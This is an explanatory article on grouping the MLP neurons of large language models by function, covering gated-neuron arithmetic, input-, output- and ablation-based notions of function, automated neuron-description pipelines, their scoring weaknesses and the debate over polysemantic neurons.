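# Grouping the MLP neurons of large language models by function

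## What an MLP neuron is and what it means to give it a function

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Most of its parameters are in its MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which consist of hundreds of thousands of small units called MLP neurons. Each neuron computes one number for each piece of text. Since 2023, researchers have used language models to write short descriptions of what single neurons respond to. Once every neuron has a description, researchers can sort the neurons into groups, such as neurons for dates or for French. People use these groups to study a model's internal organisation and to change the model, for instance by switching off a whole group to remove an ability. Both uses assume that the neurons in a group share a function, but researchers use the word "function" in several senses, and a single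 neuron can have a different function in each.

### How text passes through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the model looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model used in much of the work on neurons, each vector has 4,096 numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the usual name for this running vector, the residual stream.

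A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, so that the vector at "she" can take in something from the name three sentences earlier. The MLP part works on each token's vector separately. Both parts add their results to the stream:

stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

A later layer can cancel an earlier contribution to this sum only by adding its opposite. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by a matrix called the unembedding, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and these scores determine the probabilities for the next token. Each neuron supplies one small term in the sum, so it makes sense to ask what a single neuron contributed.

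### The gated neuron

In older models such as GPT-2 a neuron has a single vector of input weights. Most current models use a gated neuron, which has two. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, examined twelve models from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families, and all twelve have gated neurons. The neuron's activation is

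activation = SiLU(*w*_gate · *z*) × (*w*_up · *z*)

Here *z* is the residual stream after normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size. The dot is the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. SiLU is the function SiLU(*x*) = *x* / (1 + e^(−*x*)). It is close to *x* when *x* is large and positive, close to zero when *x* is large and negative, and dips to about −0.28 in between. (The Gemma models use a similar function, GeLU.) The neuron then multiplies a third fixed vector, the output vector, by its activation and adds the result to the stream.

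A toy model with a stream of three numbers shows the arithmetic. Let *w*_gate = (2, 1, 1), *w*_up = (0, 1, −1) and the output vector = (0.5, 0, −1). Suppose the stream at some token is (2, 2, −2). Its root mean square is 2, so normalisation divides by 2 and gives *z* = (1, 1, −1). The gate product is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, and SiLU(2) = 1.76. The up product is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. The activation is therefore 3.52, and the neuron adds 3.52 × (0.5, 0, −1) = (1.76, 0, −3.52) to the stream. The table repeats the calculation for two more tokens.

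| Stream before | *z* | *w*_gate · *z* | SiLU | *w*_up · *z* | Activation | Added to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, −2) | (1, 1, −1) | 2 | 1.76 | 2 | 3.52 | (1.76, 0, −3.52) |
| (2, −2, 2) | (1, −1, 1) | 2 | 1.76 | −2 | −3.52 | (−1.76, 0, 3.52) |
| (−2, 2, −2) | (−1, 1, −1) | −2 | −0.24 | 2 | −0.48 | (−0.24, 0, 0.48) |

In the second row the gate is as open as in the first, but the activation is negative, so the neuron adds its output vector with the sign flipped. The sign of the activation is called its polarity, and a neuron's two polarities can occur on quite different texts. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) shows a neuron whose most negative activations fall on passages about the Pacific Northwest of the United States and whose most positive ones fall on phrases such as "east coast". In the third row the gate is nearly shut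 but still lets a little through. Gerstner and Schütze found neurons for which rounding such small values to zero is misleading.

The sign of a gated neuron's activation has no meaning by itself. Flipping the signs of both *w*_up and the output vector reverses the sign of every activation but leaves the neuron's contribution unchanged. A positive activation therefore doesn't mean the same thing from one neuron to the next. Some standard definitions fit gated neurons poorly for this reason. For example, Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, count a neuron as having fired only when its activation is positive. That suits older neurons with one input vector, but in a gated model it ignores negative activations, which also contribute to the output.

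One reason to study neurons rather than the 4,096 entries of the residual stream is that one could rotate the stream's coordinates, adjust the weights to match, and have much the same model with different entries. The MLP activations can't be rotated this way because the SiLU curve acts on each neuron separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give this as the likely reason activations are a better unit of analysis than the MLP layer's summed output.

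Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in all. Each neuron has two polarities, which makes 917,504 things to describe. Some newer models divide each MLP layer into "experts" and run only a few of them on each token. The neurons inside an expert work the same way.

### Three senses of "function"

There are three reasonable ways to describe what a neuron does. The first is to identify the texts on which it fires, meaning its activation is far from zero. The second is to describe how its output vector changes the residual stream and so the scores of possible next tokens. The third is to switch the neuron off and see what the model does worse without it.

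Suppose a neuron fires on the names of months, and its output vector raises the scores of four-digit years, since "March" often comes before "2019". When the neuron is switched off, the model still predicts years equally well in news reports, because forty other neurons raise the same scores. But in contracts, the model starts to end sentences too early, right after the month, because a later layer had used this neuron's output as a sign that the date was unfinished. A researcher could correctly group this neuron with calendar words based on what makes it fire, with numbers based on its output, or with punctuation based on the errors caused by switching it off.

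Real neurons show the same gaps. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which adds the token "John" in two unrelated places: when the text concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper, and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of when this neuron fires never mentions John. Judged by its inputs the neuron looks like a muddle, while judged by its output it has one plain job. (It does that job with negative activations, so it is the reversed output vector that stands for "John".)

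Sometimes we need to know both what activates a unit and what it promotes to describe its function. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a unit that fires on sentences about business competition and promotes the concept of war. Together, these suggest "trade war" and "bidding war", which would be hard to guess from either one alone.

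Gerstner and Schütze distinguish enrichment neurons, whose output vector points in the direction that the neuron detects, from depletion neurons, whose output vector points the opposite way. For example, two neurons might both fire when the stream favours "review" as the next word, but one makes that word more likely and the other less likely. Lists of the texts that make each neuron fire would be nearly identical.

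A neuron can promote certain words without affecting the model's answer, and this gap is the hardest to see without an experiment. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four models whether plain factual statements were true or false. From the weights alone, they picked out the neurons and other components whose output promotes or suppresses words for truth and falsity. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, giving a single neuron the activation it would have had on a matching statement with the opposite truth value reduced the model's margin in favour of the right answer by about 52.7%. Other components that promoted or suppressed truth words just as clearly had no measurable effect, and some pushed against the correct verdict. A group of "truth neurons" chosen by output would have mixed all of these together.

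### Switching neurons off

The usual experiment for the third sense is ablation, switching off one or more neurons to see what the model loses. The simplest version sets each neuron's activation to zero. If a neuron's activation is rarely near zero, this gives the rest of the model an unusual input, which may cause some of the damage. Many researchers therefore prefer mean ablation, which sets the activation to its average over a set of texts.

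A more serious weakness of ablation is that the rest of the model can compensate for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found this in a seven-billion-parameter version of the language model Chinchilla. After the researchers knocked out one attention layer, another attention layer had a larger effect and partly replaced it. This was odd because nobody ablates a model during training, so it has no reason to learn to compensate. Ahmad and colleagues offer an explanation that requires no such learning. Some components act as counterweights in the intact model, opposing a strong neuron roughly in proportion to its signal. When the signal weakens, their opposition weakens too, which looks like a repair from outside. In Llama, one counterweight went from 0.10 against the verdict to 0.25 in favour of it as the researchers first weakened the main neuron's signal and then reversed it. Across the four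 models, 68 of 81 downstream components changed in proportion to the signal. Most of these were counterweights, and the rest pushed in the same direction as the main neuron. The result covers a single task, and the proportional rule holds only within the range of signals that occur naturally.

The damage from ablating a group of neurons may not equal the sum of the damage from ablating each one separately, because the group may contain a strong neuron along with others that counteract it. Finding out what a group does therefore requires ablating its neurons together.

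### Why many researchers left neurons aside

Researchers first tried to interpret networks one neuron at a time. This went well for a while, but they kept finding neurons that appeared to have several unrelated functions, which they called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The leading explanation, which gained ground from 2022, was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This can work if only a few concepts are active at any moment, because their combinations then seldom interfere with one another. But each neuron belongs to many combinations, so the texts that activate it will look unrelated.

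If that is right, researchers should look for the combinations. Bricken and colleagues did so with a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that re-expresses a model's activations as a larger set of features. Training rewards it for rebuilding the original activations accurately and penalises it for using many features at once, so only a few are active at a time. They extracted as many as 131,072 features from a layer of 512 neurons. Many of these features were far easier to describe than the neurons, and much of the field followed their approach.

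Polysemanticity can occur without superposition, although people often treat it as proof of superposition. Bricken and colleagues show this with a small calculation. Their model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and there are four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model gets that one right and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires in two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that fires in two contexts, even though no concept is spread over a combination of neurons.

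Part of the case against neurons also came from studies that compared autoencoder features with the summed output of the MLP layer instead of the activations of its neurons, as Arora and colleagues point out. In their tests on Llama-3.1-8B, accounting for the same behaviour took about a hundred times fewer units with the activations than with that output. When they used a better method to rank neurons, kept about 200 and set the other MLP neurons to their averages, the model still chose between singular and plural verbs almost as it had before. Interest in neurons has since revived, though researchers disagree about how many of them are polysemantic and about superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, accepts something like superposition in the residual stream but doubts that it extends to the neurons.

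### Why group neurons at all

Even if every neuron had one clear function, there would be too many to read. At one minute for each polarity of each neuron, a person would need more than seven years of full-time work to read Llama-3.1-8B, which is small by current standards. Looking only at the neurons that matter for a given token is of limited help, because larger models can need many more of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep for each token to leave its predictions nearly unchanged, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

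The other reason is that anyone who wants to change a model's behaviour has to choose which neurons to change, and one is rarely enough. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, and that those neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact. A group of related neurons is therefore the natural target. Choi and colleagues built their descriptions partly so that a user could find all the neurons tied to a misleading detail in a prompt and turn them down together.

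Groups could also help with fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a smaller body of text and for a particular purpose. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned to follow instructions. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights but leaves every neuron in its place, so one can compare each neuron before and after. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses this comparison to find hidden behaviours that fine-tuning has put into a model. The same correspondence between neurons lets people who merge several fine-tuned models into one treat some neurons differently from others.

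All of these uses depend on which sense of "function" was used to form the groups. Gur-Arieh and colleagues observe that most automatic descriptions cover only the inputs that make a unit fire. An edit, however, takes effect through the output vector. Searching a database of such descriptions for neurons about John will therefore not turn up neuron 2,760.

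## How a neuron's function is described

When researchers group neurons by their descriptions, a wrong description puts a neuron in the wrong group. The usual method of describing neurons dates from May 2023, and most later methods follow the same basic steps. One model writes a description from texts that activate the neuron, and another tests whether the description predicts where the neuron fires.

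### OpenAI's method of 2023

People used to work out what a neuron did by reading the texts that activated it. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 do this for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters.

Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, summarise the procedure. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and kept the 20 on which a given neuron fired most strongly. Texts like these are the neuron's exemplars. GPT-4 received them, with the neuron's activation at each token, and produced a short explanation such as "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s". A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, then received the explanation and a text but no activations, and had to predict the activation at every token on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the Pearson correlation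 between the real activations *a* and the predicted ones *p*:

score = average of (*a* − mean of *a*)(*p* − mean of *p*) / (standard deviation of *a* × standard deviation of *p*)

The score is 1 when the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real activations, and about 0 when the two are unrelated. Scale doesn't affect the score, so predictions that are always half the real activations still score 1.

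Bills and colleagues also used a stricter test called ablation scoring. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 XL runs, and measures how much the model's next-token predictions change. It then divides that change by the change from holding the neuron at its average, and subtracts the result from 1. An explanation scores 1 if the replacement doesn't change the predictions, and 0 if it changes them as much as the average does. Because this test takes too much computation to run on every neuron, the researchers mostly used correlation, which they found tracked ablation scores reasonably well.

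OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons, and the vast majority scored poorly, with an average of 0.151. About 1,700 scored 0.8 or more, but most of those neurons were not very interesting. Scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply when the researchers applied the method to larger models. People wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did, although GPT-4's explanations improved when the researchers had it generate counterexamples and revise.

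A low score doesn't show whether GPT-4 missed the pattern, the neuron has several functions, or the neuron responds to something that people have no word for. To investigate, the researchers searched for directions, meaning weighted combinations of neurons, that would be easier to explain than single neurons. In layer 10 these directions scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. This gap is weaker evidence against neurons than it looks, because the search adjusted each direction specifically to raise its score, while the neurons were left as training had produced them.

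### Transluce's pipeline

In October 2024, Choi and colleagues at the interpretability startup Transluce published descriptions of every MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They followed the outline of OpenAI's method but changed nearly every step.

The exemplars came from a million conversations between people and chatbots and from ten billion tokens of web text. The researchers used both because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on web text but now works as a chat model, and some neurons might fire mainly on chat. For each neuron, they collected the texts with the most positive activations and, separately, those with the most negative, so every neuron has two descriptions. They also divided the texts into three parts, one to supply exemplars for writing descriptions, one for choosing among the descriptions, and one for final tests.

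The explainer was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model. It saw 10 to 20 exemplars with the strongly activating tokens in double curly brackets. Choi and colleagues also tried the format Bills and colleagues had used, which lists every token next to its activation, but the scores were lower, perhaps because the numbers break up the text. Scores also fell when they asked the explainer to reason step by step or showed it more worked examples. Choi and colleagues suspect that both changes made the explainer's answers too similar. The method needs varied answers because it generates many candidate descriptions and keeps the best.

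One example is neuron 8,883 in layer 31, the last layer. Its exemplars include an American securities notice in capital letters, a passage of Russian about data sets, a bug report for the Fedora operating system and an Italian sentence about black holes. The explainer produced five candidate descriptions for the neuron's positive activations.

| Candidate description (shortened) | Score |
|---|---|
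| Delimited terms, especially technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
| Tokens with particular capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB", "CAB" and "НАБ" | 0.86 |
| Terms from technical information or official documents | 0.01 |
| Mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |

The texts have no common subject, but each contains the letters "ab" or their Cyrillic equivalent: "ABLE" in the notice, "наборов" in the Russian, "NOTABUG" in the bug report and "stabilito" in the Italian. The candidate about official documents fits the notice and the bug report and would seem sensible to a reader, but it predicts almost nothing. The candidate about stability apparently treats "stab" as part of a word's meaning, when only the letters matter. A pipeline that drew only one of these five candidates would have had a four in five chance of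 recording a description that scores 0.28 or less. A later search for neurons about official documents might then have returned this neuron, which responds to the letters "ab".

To choose among candidate descriptions, Choi and colleagues scored each one on 25 new texts: the 20 on which the neuron fired most strongly and 5 drawn at random. Using a large prompted model as the simulator was too slow for this many neurons, so they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict activations directly. Training a good simulator requires accurate descriptions, but they needed a good simulator to find them. They therefore trained a first simulator on randomly chosen candidates, used it to pick the best candidate for each of 2,000 other neurons, and trained the final simulator on those descriptions.

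They then used the winning descriptions to train a better explainer, which is called distillation. For 2,000 neurons they drew 50 candidates per polarity and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to produce the winner directly. Drawing 50 candidates from the fine-tuned explainer gave descriptions as good as drawing about 150 from the original. The published database has the best of 25 candidates from the fine-tuned explainer for each polarity of every neuron. The explainer cost $15,951 and the simulator $5,174, which together is about $0.046 per neuron.

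For comparison, a member of the team described 100 randomly chosen neurons by hand, one polarity each. This person saw the same exemplars and could revise a description after seeing its score. On fresh texts, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55, and the automatic description scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons. The human work took an average of 3.6 minutes per neuron.

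The comparison somewhat favours the automatic descriptions, because the simulator had been trained on descriptions of the same kind. When Choi and colleagues repeated the scoring with a larger Llama model that had no such training, the automatic descriptions still scored higher on average, 0.38 to 0.34, but by a smaller margin. Scores also vary widely across neurons and layers. The mean score falls from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rises. In layers 14 to 18 and 30 to 31, the scores form two clusters, one of well-described neurons and one of badly described ones.

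Other researchers have changed what the pipeline produces. *NeuronScope* (2026), for example, gives one neuron several descriptions.

### Descriptions from the output side

All the descriptions so far cover only what makes a neuron fire and leave out what its firing does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops, which might help the model capitalise the next word or count sentences.

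The simplest way to describe a neuron's output is to multiply its output vector by the unembedding matrix. This projection onto the vocabulary shows how much the neuron would directly raise or lower each token's score. Take the toy neuron from the previous section, whose output vector is (0.5, 0, −1), and suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens.

| Token | Its vector in the unembedding | Projection | Effect at activation 3.52 | Effect at activation −3.52 |
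|---|---|---|---|---|
| "2019" | (0, 1, −2) | 2 | +7.04 | −7.04 |
| "March" | (2, 0, 0) | 1 | +3.52 | −3.52 |
| "the" | (1, 1, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "blue" | (0, 2, 1) | −1 | −3.52 | +3.52 |

At positive activations the neuron mainly promotes "2019". At negative activations it promotes "blue", the token at the bottom of the list. For a gated neuron, then, the lowest-scoring tokens deserve as much attention as the highest-scoring ones. (The table leaves out normalisation and anything that later layers do with the neuron's output.)

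Gur-Arieh and colleagues automated this method. They projected the output vector, took the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens, and had GPT-4o-mini describe what the tokens had in common. They also tried measuring the neuron's effect directly, by running the model on 32 short random texts with the neuron held at a high activation and recording which tokens' scores changed most on average. Unlike the projection, this measurement includes whatever later layers do in response.

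Both methods take much less computation than collecting exemplars. For all the MLP features of the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, collecting exemplars from a small sample of text took about 140 times as much computation as projecting and about 390 times as much as measuring the change. With a sample large enough to represent the model's training data, the gap grows to a factor of ten million or more.

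To compare these descriptions with ones drawn from exemplars, Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested descriptions of 2,560 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the neuron, according to its description, and five unrelated ones. The description passed if the first five produced a higher average activation. For the output test, they had Llama continue openings such as "I think" while they held the neuron at various strong activations, and did the same with two other randomly chosen neurons. They then gave a language model the description and the three sets of continuations, and asked it to pick the set that matched. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed.

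| Evidence behind the description | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Exemplars, one description | 85.6 | 36.9 |
| Exemplars, Transluce's pipeline | 89.8 | 39.0 |
| Projection onto the vocabulary | 71.2 | 45.8 |
| Measured change in token scores | 74.0 | 43.8 |
| All three kinds of evidence in one prompt | 86.2 | 41.8 |
| Three separate descriptions joined together | 84.9 | 44.6 |
| Guessing | about 50 | 33.3 |

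Transluce's descriptions are the best guide to when a neuron fires, but they beat guessing on the output test by less than six points. The projection beats guessing by about twice as much. Simply joining the separate descriptions comes close to the best result on both tests, so it is a sensible default when the groups' purpose isn't yet known. *ADAG* (2026), which describes groups of neurons, likewise uses separate prompts for the texts that activate a neuron and the continuations it contributes to.

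Even the best result on the output test is low. Part of the reason may be that one MLP neuron changes the stream only slightly, so holding it at a high value doesn't always change the text recognisably. The test is also noisy, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge. The projection works worse in early layers, whose output passes through many more layers before it reaches the unembedding, and it can't describe a function that no token expresses, such as tracking a position in the text.

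Input and output descriptions often agree. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared them by hand for 100 sparse-autoencoder features and judged them similar in 41% of cases. In 23% the output description was a more general version of the input description, in another 23% the two covered different but compatible aspects, and in 13% they had no clear relation. The descriptions had already passed both tests, so mismatches may well be more common among ordinary neurons.

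### Splitting a neuron's weights into parts

A neuron's list of projected tokens is easy to describe when the tokens are related, but harder when the neuron promotes several unrelated things. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) try to separate these things using only the weights, with a method they call ROTATE.

The method relies on kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values lie very far from the rest. The kurtosis of a vector's token scores is 3 if they follow a bell curve, and about 998 if the vector raises ten tokens out of 10,000 by the same amount and leaves the others unchanged. Avrahamy and colleagues expected a vector with one clear meaning to have high kurtosis, because it should strongly affect a small set of related tokens and hardly affect the rest. They checked this on neurons that earlier researchers had tied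 to single concepts. The typical one had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and higher than 95% in OLMo-7B.

Given one of a neuron's weight vectors, *w*, ROTATE looks for a vector *v* of the same length that minimises

loss = −λ log(1 + kurtosis of *v*'s token scores) + 1 − cos(*w*, *v*)

The kurtosis term favours vectors that single out a few tokens. The cosine measures how closely *v* points in the same direction as *w*. Without it, the search could settle on any vector that singles out a few tokens, even one unrelated to the neuron. The number λ sets the balance between the two. Avrahamy and colleagues call each vector the search finds a vocabulary channel. After finding one, the method masks the tokens that stood out in it and searches again, 50 times in all.

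Removing a channel affects the behaviour associated with it. When Avrahamy and colleagues removed one channel from the vector *w*_gate, the activation fell nearly to zero on texts that matched the channel and stayed almost unchanged on the neuron's other top texts. They also inserted the neuron's output vector into a prompt that gets the model to repeat what it is given, and counted the words the model produced. Removing a channel from this vector made the words associated with that channel 87% to 90% rarer, while removing a different channel made them somewhat more common. This shows that the model can use the output channels separately when it is given the vector by itself, but in ordinary text they all act together whenever the neuron fires.

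In another test of the channels' descriptions, a language model wrote sentences that fit a channel's description and sentences that didn't. For 46% to 71% of descriptions, depending on the model and layer, the sentences that fit activated the neuron significantly more than those that didn't. The figure was 33% to 49% for features from sparse autoencoders and 17% to 25% for random channels.

The description of a whole neuron merges the descriptions of 50 channels, 25 from *w*_gate and 25 from *w*_up. A language model then read a text that activated the neuron and chose whether the merged description or Transluce's description of the same neuron better explained the activation. On texts ranked between 100th and 500th by activation, the model chose the merged description 63% to 69% of the time. Transluce's descriptions are at a disadvantage on these texts because they summarise only the very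 strongest activations.

This is good evidence that descriptions based on top exemplars miss part of what a neuron responds to, but it doesn't show that the merged descriptions are more accurate overall. Every text in the comparison activated the neuron, so the comparison favors broader descriptions and doesn't penalize them for covering texts that don't activate it. ROTATE finds the channels from the weights alone, but the model that described them was also given texts that activated them. Because *w*_gate and *w*_up are both input weights, a merged description covers only what activates the neuron.

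### What a simulation score measures

A simulation score cutoff for including neurons in a group, such as 0.6, is meaningful only if the simulator and the texts stay fixed. Transluce's descriptions of the same neurons averaged 0.61 with one simulator and 0.38 with another, with no change to the descriptions. Feldhus and Kopf point out that a high score may reflect the simulator's skill at matching patterns more than the quality of the description.

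The choice of texts matters just as much. Bills and colleagues and Choi and colleagues both used only the strongest activations, and Bills and colleagues showed the explainer just 20 texts out of 50,000. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions may not cover a neuron's weaker activations, and that some neurons with a large influence on an answer are only weakly active when the model produces it. While using Transluce's tool for exploring and steering the model, they found "bible" neurons that were active on texts unrelated to the Bible. Turning down a group of such neurons will also change the model's behaviour on those texts.

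The scores also do little to catch descriptions that are too broad. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the description "year 2000 and 2001". Suppose that each year appears in one text in a thousand, and never in the same text. Treat each text as a single yes or no, and let *p* be 0.001. Over all texts, the correlation between the description and the neuron is

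√((1 − 2*p*) / (2(1 − *p*))) ≈ 0.71

so a test on the whole collection would clearly penalise the mistake. But Choi and colleagues scored on the 20 strongest texts plus 5 random ones. The strongest texts all contain "2000", and the chance that any of the 5 random texts contains "2001" is about 0.5%. The wrong description would get a perfect score 99.5% of the time. (In practice the simulator predicts every token, so an extremely broad description such as "nouns" would lose points on the other tokens in the top texts. A near miss like this one would not.) Choi and colleagues included the random texts precisely to penalise broad descriptions, but five are too few to do it.

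Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested this weakness in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, using neurons from vision and language models. They started with labels for the texts or pictures that fit each neuron's best description. They then doubled the number of labels by adding wrong ones at random, as if the description had become too broad, and checked whether the score fell. Plain correlation fell for 99.9% of neurons, but for only 60% when half the sample came from the strongest activations. When a description was checked only against texts that activate the neuron, which is common practice, the score never fell. Five of the 18 measures, including plain correlation, passed both this test and a matching one for descriptions that are too narrow.

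They also tested the measures on neurons whose function was already known, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier, and checked how well each measure ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. Plain correlation scored 0.88, where 1 is a perfect ranking, and correlation on the top-heavy sample scored 0.66. Scoring descriptions on a random sample of texts avoids this problem, but it takes a lot of compute. Most neurons rarely fire, so the sample has to be large to include enough activations.

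Descriptions that are too broad make groups look more uniform than they are. For example, a neuron for "2000" will join a group for years if its description mentions years in general. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) found in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* that automatic explanations of autoencoder features also tend to be too broad, so replacing neurons with features doesn't remove the problem.

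Vague wording in descriptions also makes neurons harder to group. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of OpenAI's explanations. They ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza, and whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. The explanations don't settle these questions, so two people sorting neurons by hand could reasonably put the same one in different groups.

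### From predicting a neuron to knowing its effect

Huang and colleagues carried out the first thorough check of OpenAI's explanations. They tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8, the best 0.6%. For each neuron, a language model listed words that fitted the explanation and wrote sentences containing them. The researchers also searched a large body of text for other words that activated the neuron.

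The neurons fired on 64% of the words that fitted their explanations, and the explanations covered 50% of the words on which the neurons fired. For example, a neuron for "days of the week" didn't fire on "Thursday" in one sentence but did fire in a sentence about Philadelphia. Among these 300 neurons, higher simulation scores didn't go with more accurate explanations (the correlation was −0.1).

They also took, for each explanation, the 16 neurons with the most similar explanations and trained a simple classifier on their combined activations to predict whether a word fitted the explanation. These groups reached an F1 score, which accounts for both false positives and false negatives, of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for 16 random neurons from the same layer. The similarity of the explanations therefore contributed very little to the groups' apparent success, almost all of which came from having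 16 neurons and a trained classifier. Any claim that a functional group detects a concept well needs the same comparison with random neurons.

Even a perfect description of when a neuron fires doesn't show whether the model uses the neuron. To test this, Huang and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and selected neurons based on their explanations. They replaced those neurons' activations with the ones recorded when the prompt named the year 2000. If the neurons carry the year, the model should answer 2001. They ran similar tests for places, numbers, verbs and expressions of time, which together account for about 80,000 of OpenAI's explanations. On most tasks, neurons chosen by explanation had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Only the explanations about numbers did better than random selection.

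The effect was far larger when the researchers chose neurons by measuring which ones fired on the relevant words but not on others. In the first layer, the best fifth of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect. So groups of a few hundred neurons did carry the information, but the explanations didn't identify the right neurons.

These results concern an old model and the earliest automatic explanations. Transluce's descriptions predict activations much better, yet they too did only a little better than guessing on the output test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues. Better prediction may not help, since Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite earlier work which found that several input-based scores were negatively correlated with a score based on intervening in the model. Groups formed from input descriptions can be used to study what a model detects. To change what the model does, it is safer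 to choose neurons by their output vectors or, as Huang and colleagues did, by measuring their activations on the task.

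## Whether a neuron has one function

Assigning each neuron to one group makes sense only if each has one main function. Much of the field came to doubt that neurons do after 2020, when polysemantic neurons became the standard evidence against interpreting a network one neuron at a time. In late 2026, researchers at Anthropic and at Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that most neurons do have one main function.

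### The early evidence against single neurons

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in an image classifier, InceptionV1, and responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Bricken and colleagues described a language-model neuron that responds to citations, HTTP requests and Korean text. They also rated neurons from the same model for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. But that model had a single layer of 512 neurons and was trained on the Pile, a very varied collection of text. Llama-3.1-8B has almost 900 times as many neurons, so the ratings are weak evidence about current models.

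Another objection concerned the texts that researchers used. Shone and Dunlap cite a 2021 finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that the explanation of a neuron changes with the dataset. For example, the texts that activate a neuron most strongly might all be about elections in a news archive, but all be lists of quantities in a recipe collection. A researcher with only one of these datasets would record a single clear function and have no reason to doubt it. The low explanation scores that Bills and colleagues reported for GPT-2 XL were also evidence against the idea that each neuron has one function.

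The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives another possible reason for mixed neurons, besides superposition and the case that Bricken and colleagues calculated. A model may have enough neurons for all its concepts but not give each concept its own neuron. For example, a model with two neurons might represent food by the activations (1, 1) and law by (1, −1). The two concepts don't interfere, because the dot product of the vectors is 1 − 1 = 0. But the first neuron has the same activation for both, so no single label fits it. The second neuron is positive for food and negative for law, so it can be given a separate label for each polarity.

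### Giving a neuron several descriptions

Some researchers accepted that neurons have several functions and tried to list them. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) did this for image models. They split a polysemantic neuron into several "virtual" neurons by finding the circuit, or set of connected components, that produces each of its functions.

In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf and colleagues (2025) generate several descriptions of each neuron in a language model and score them in two ways. One score measures how well each description fits the neuron's activations, compared with a control set of texts. The other uses cosine similarity to measure how much the descriptions differ, and a neuron with dissimilar descriptions counts as highly polysemantic. One neuron in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL received descriptions about quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions,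 and indefinite articles before nouns. Kopf and colleagues conclude that individual units represent very diverse sets of concepts. However, their diversity score compares descriptions of inputs, and a neuron can do the same thing in response to two dissimilar inputs.

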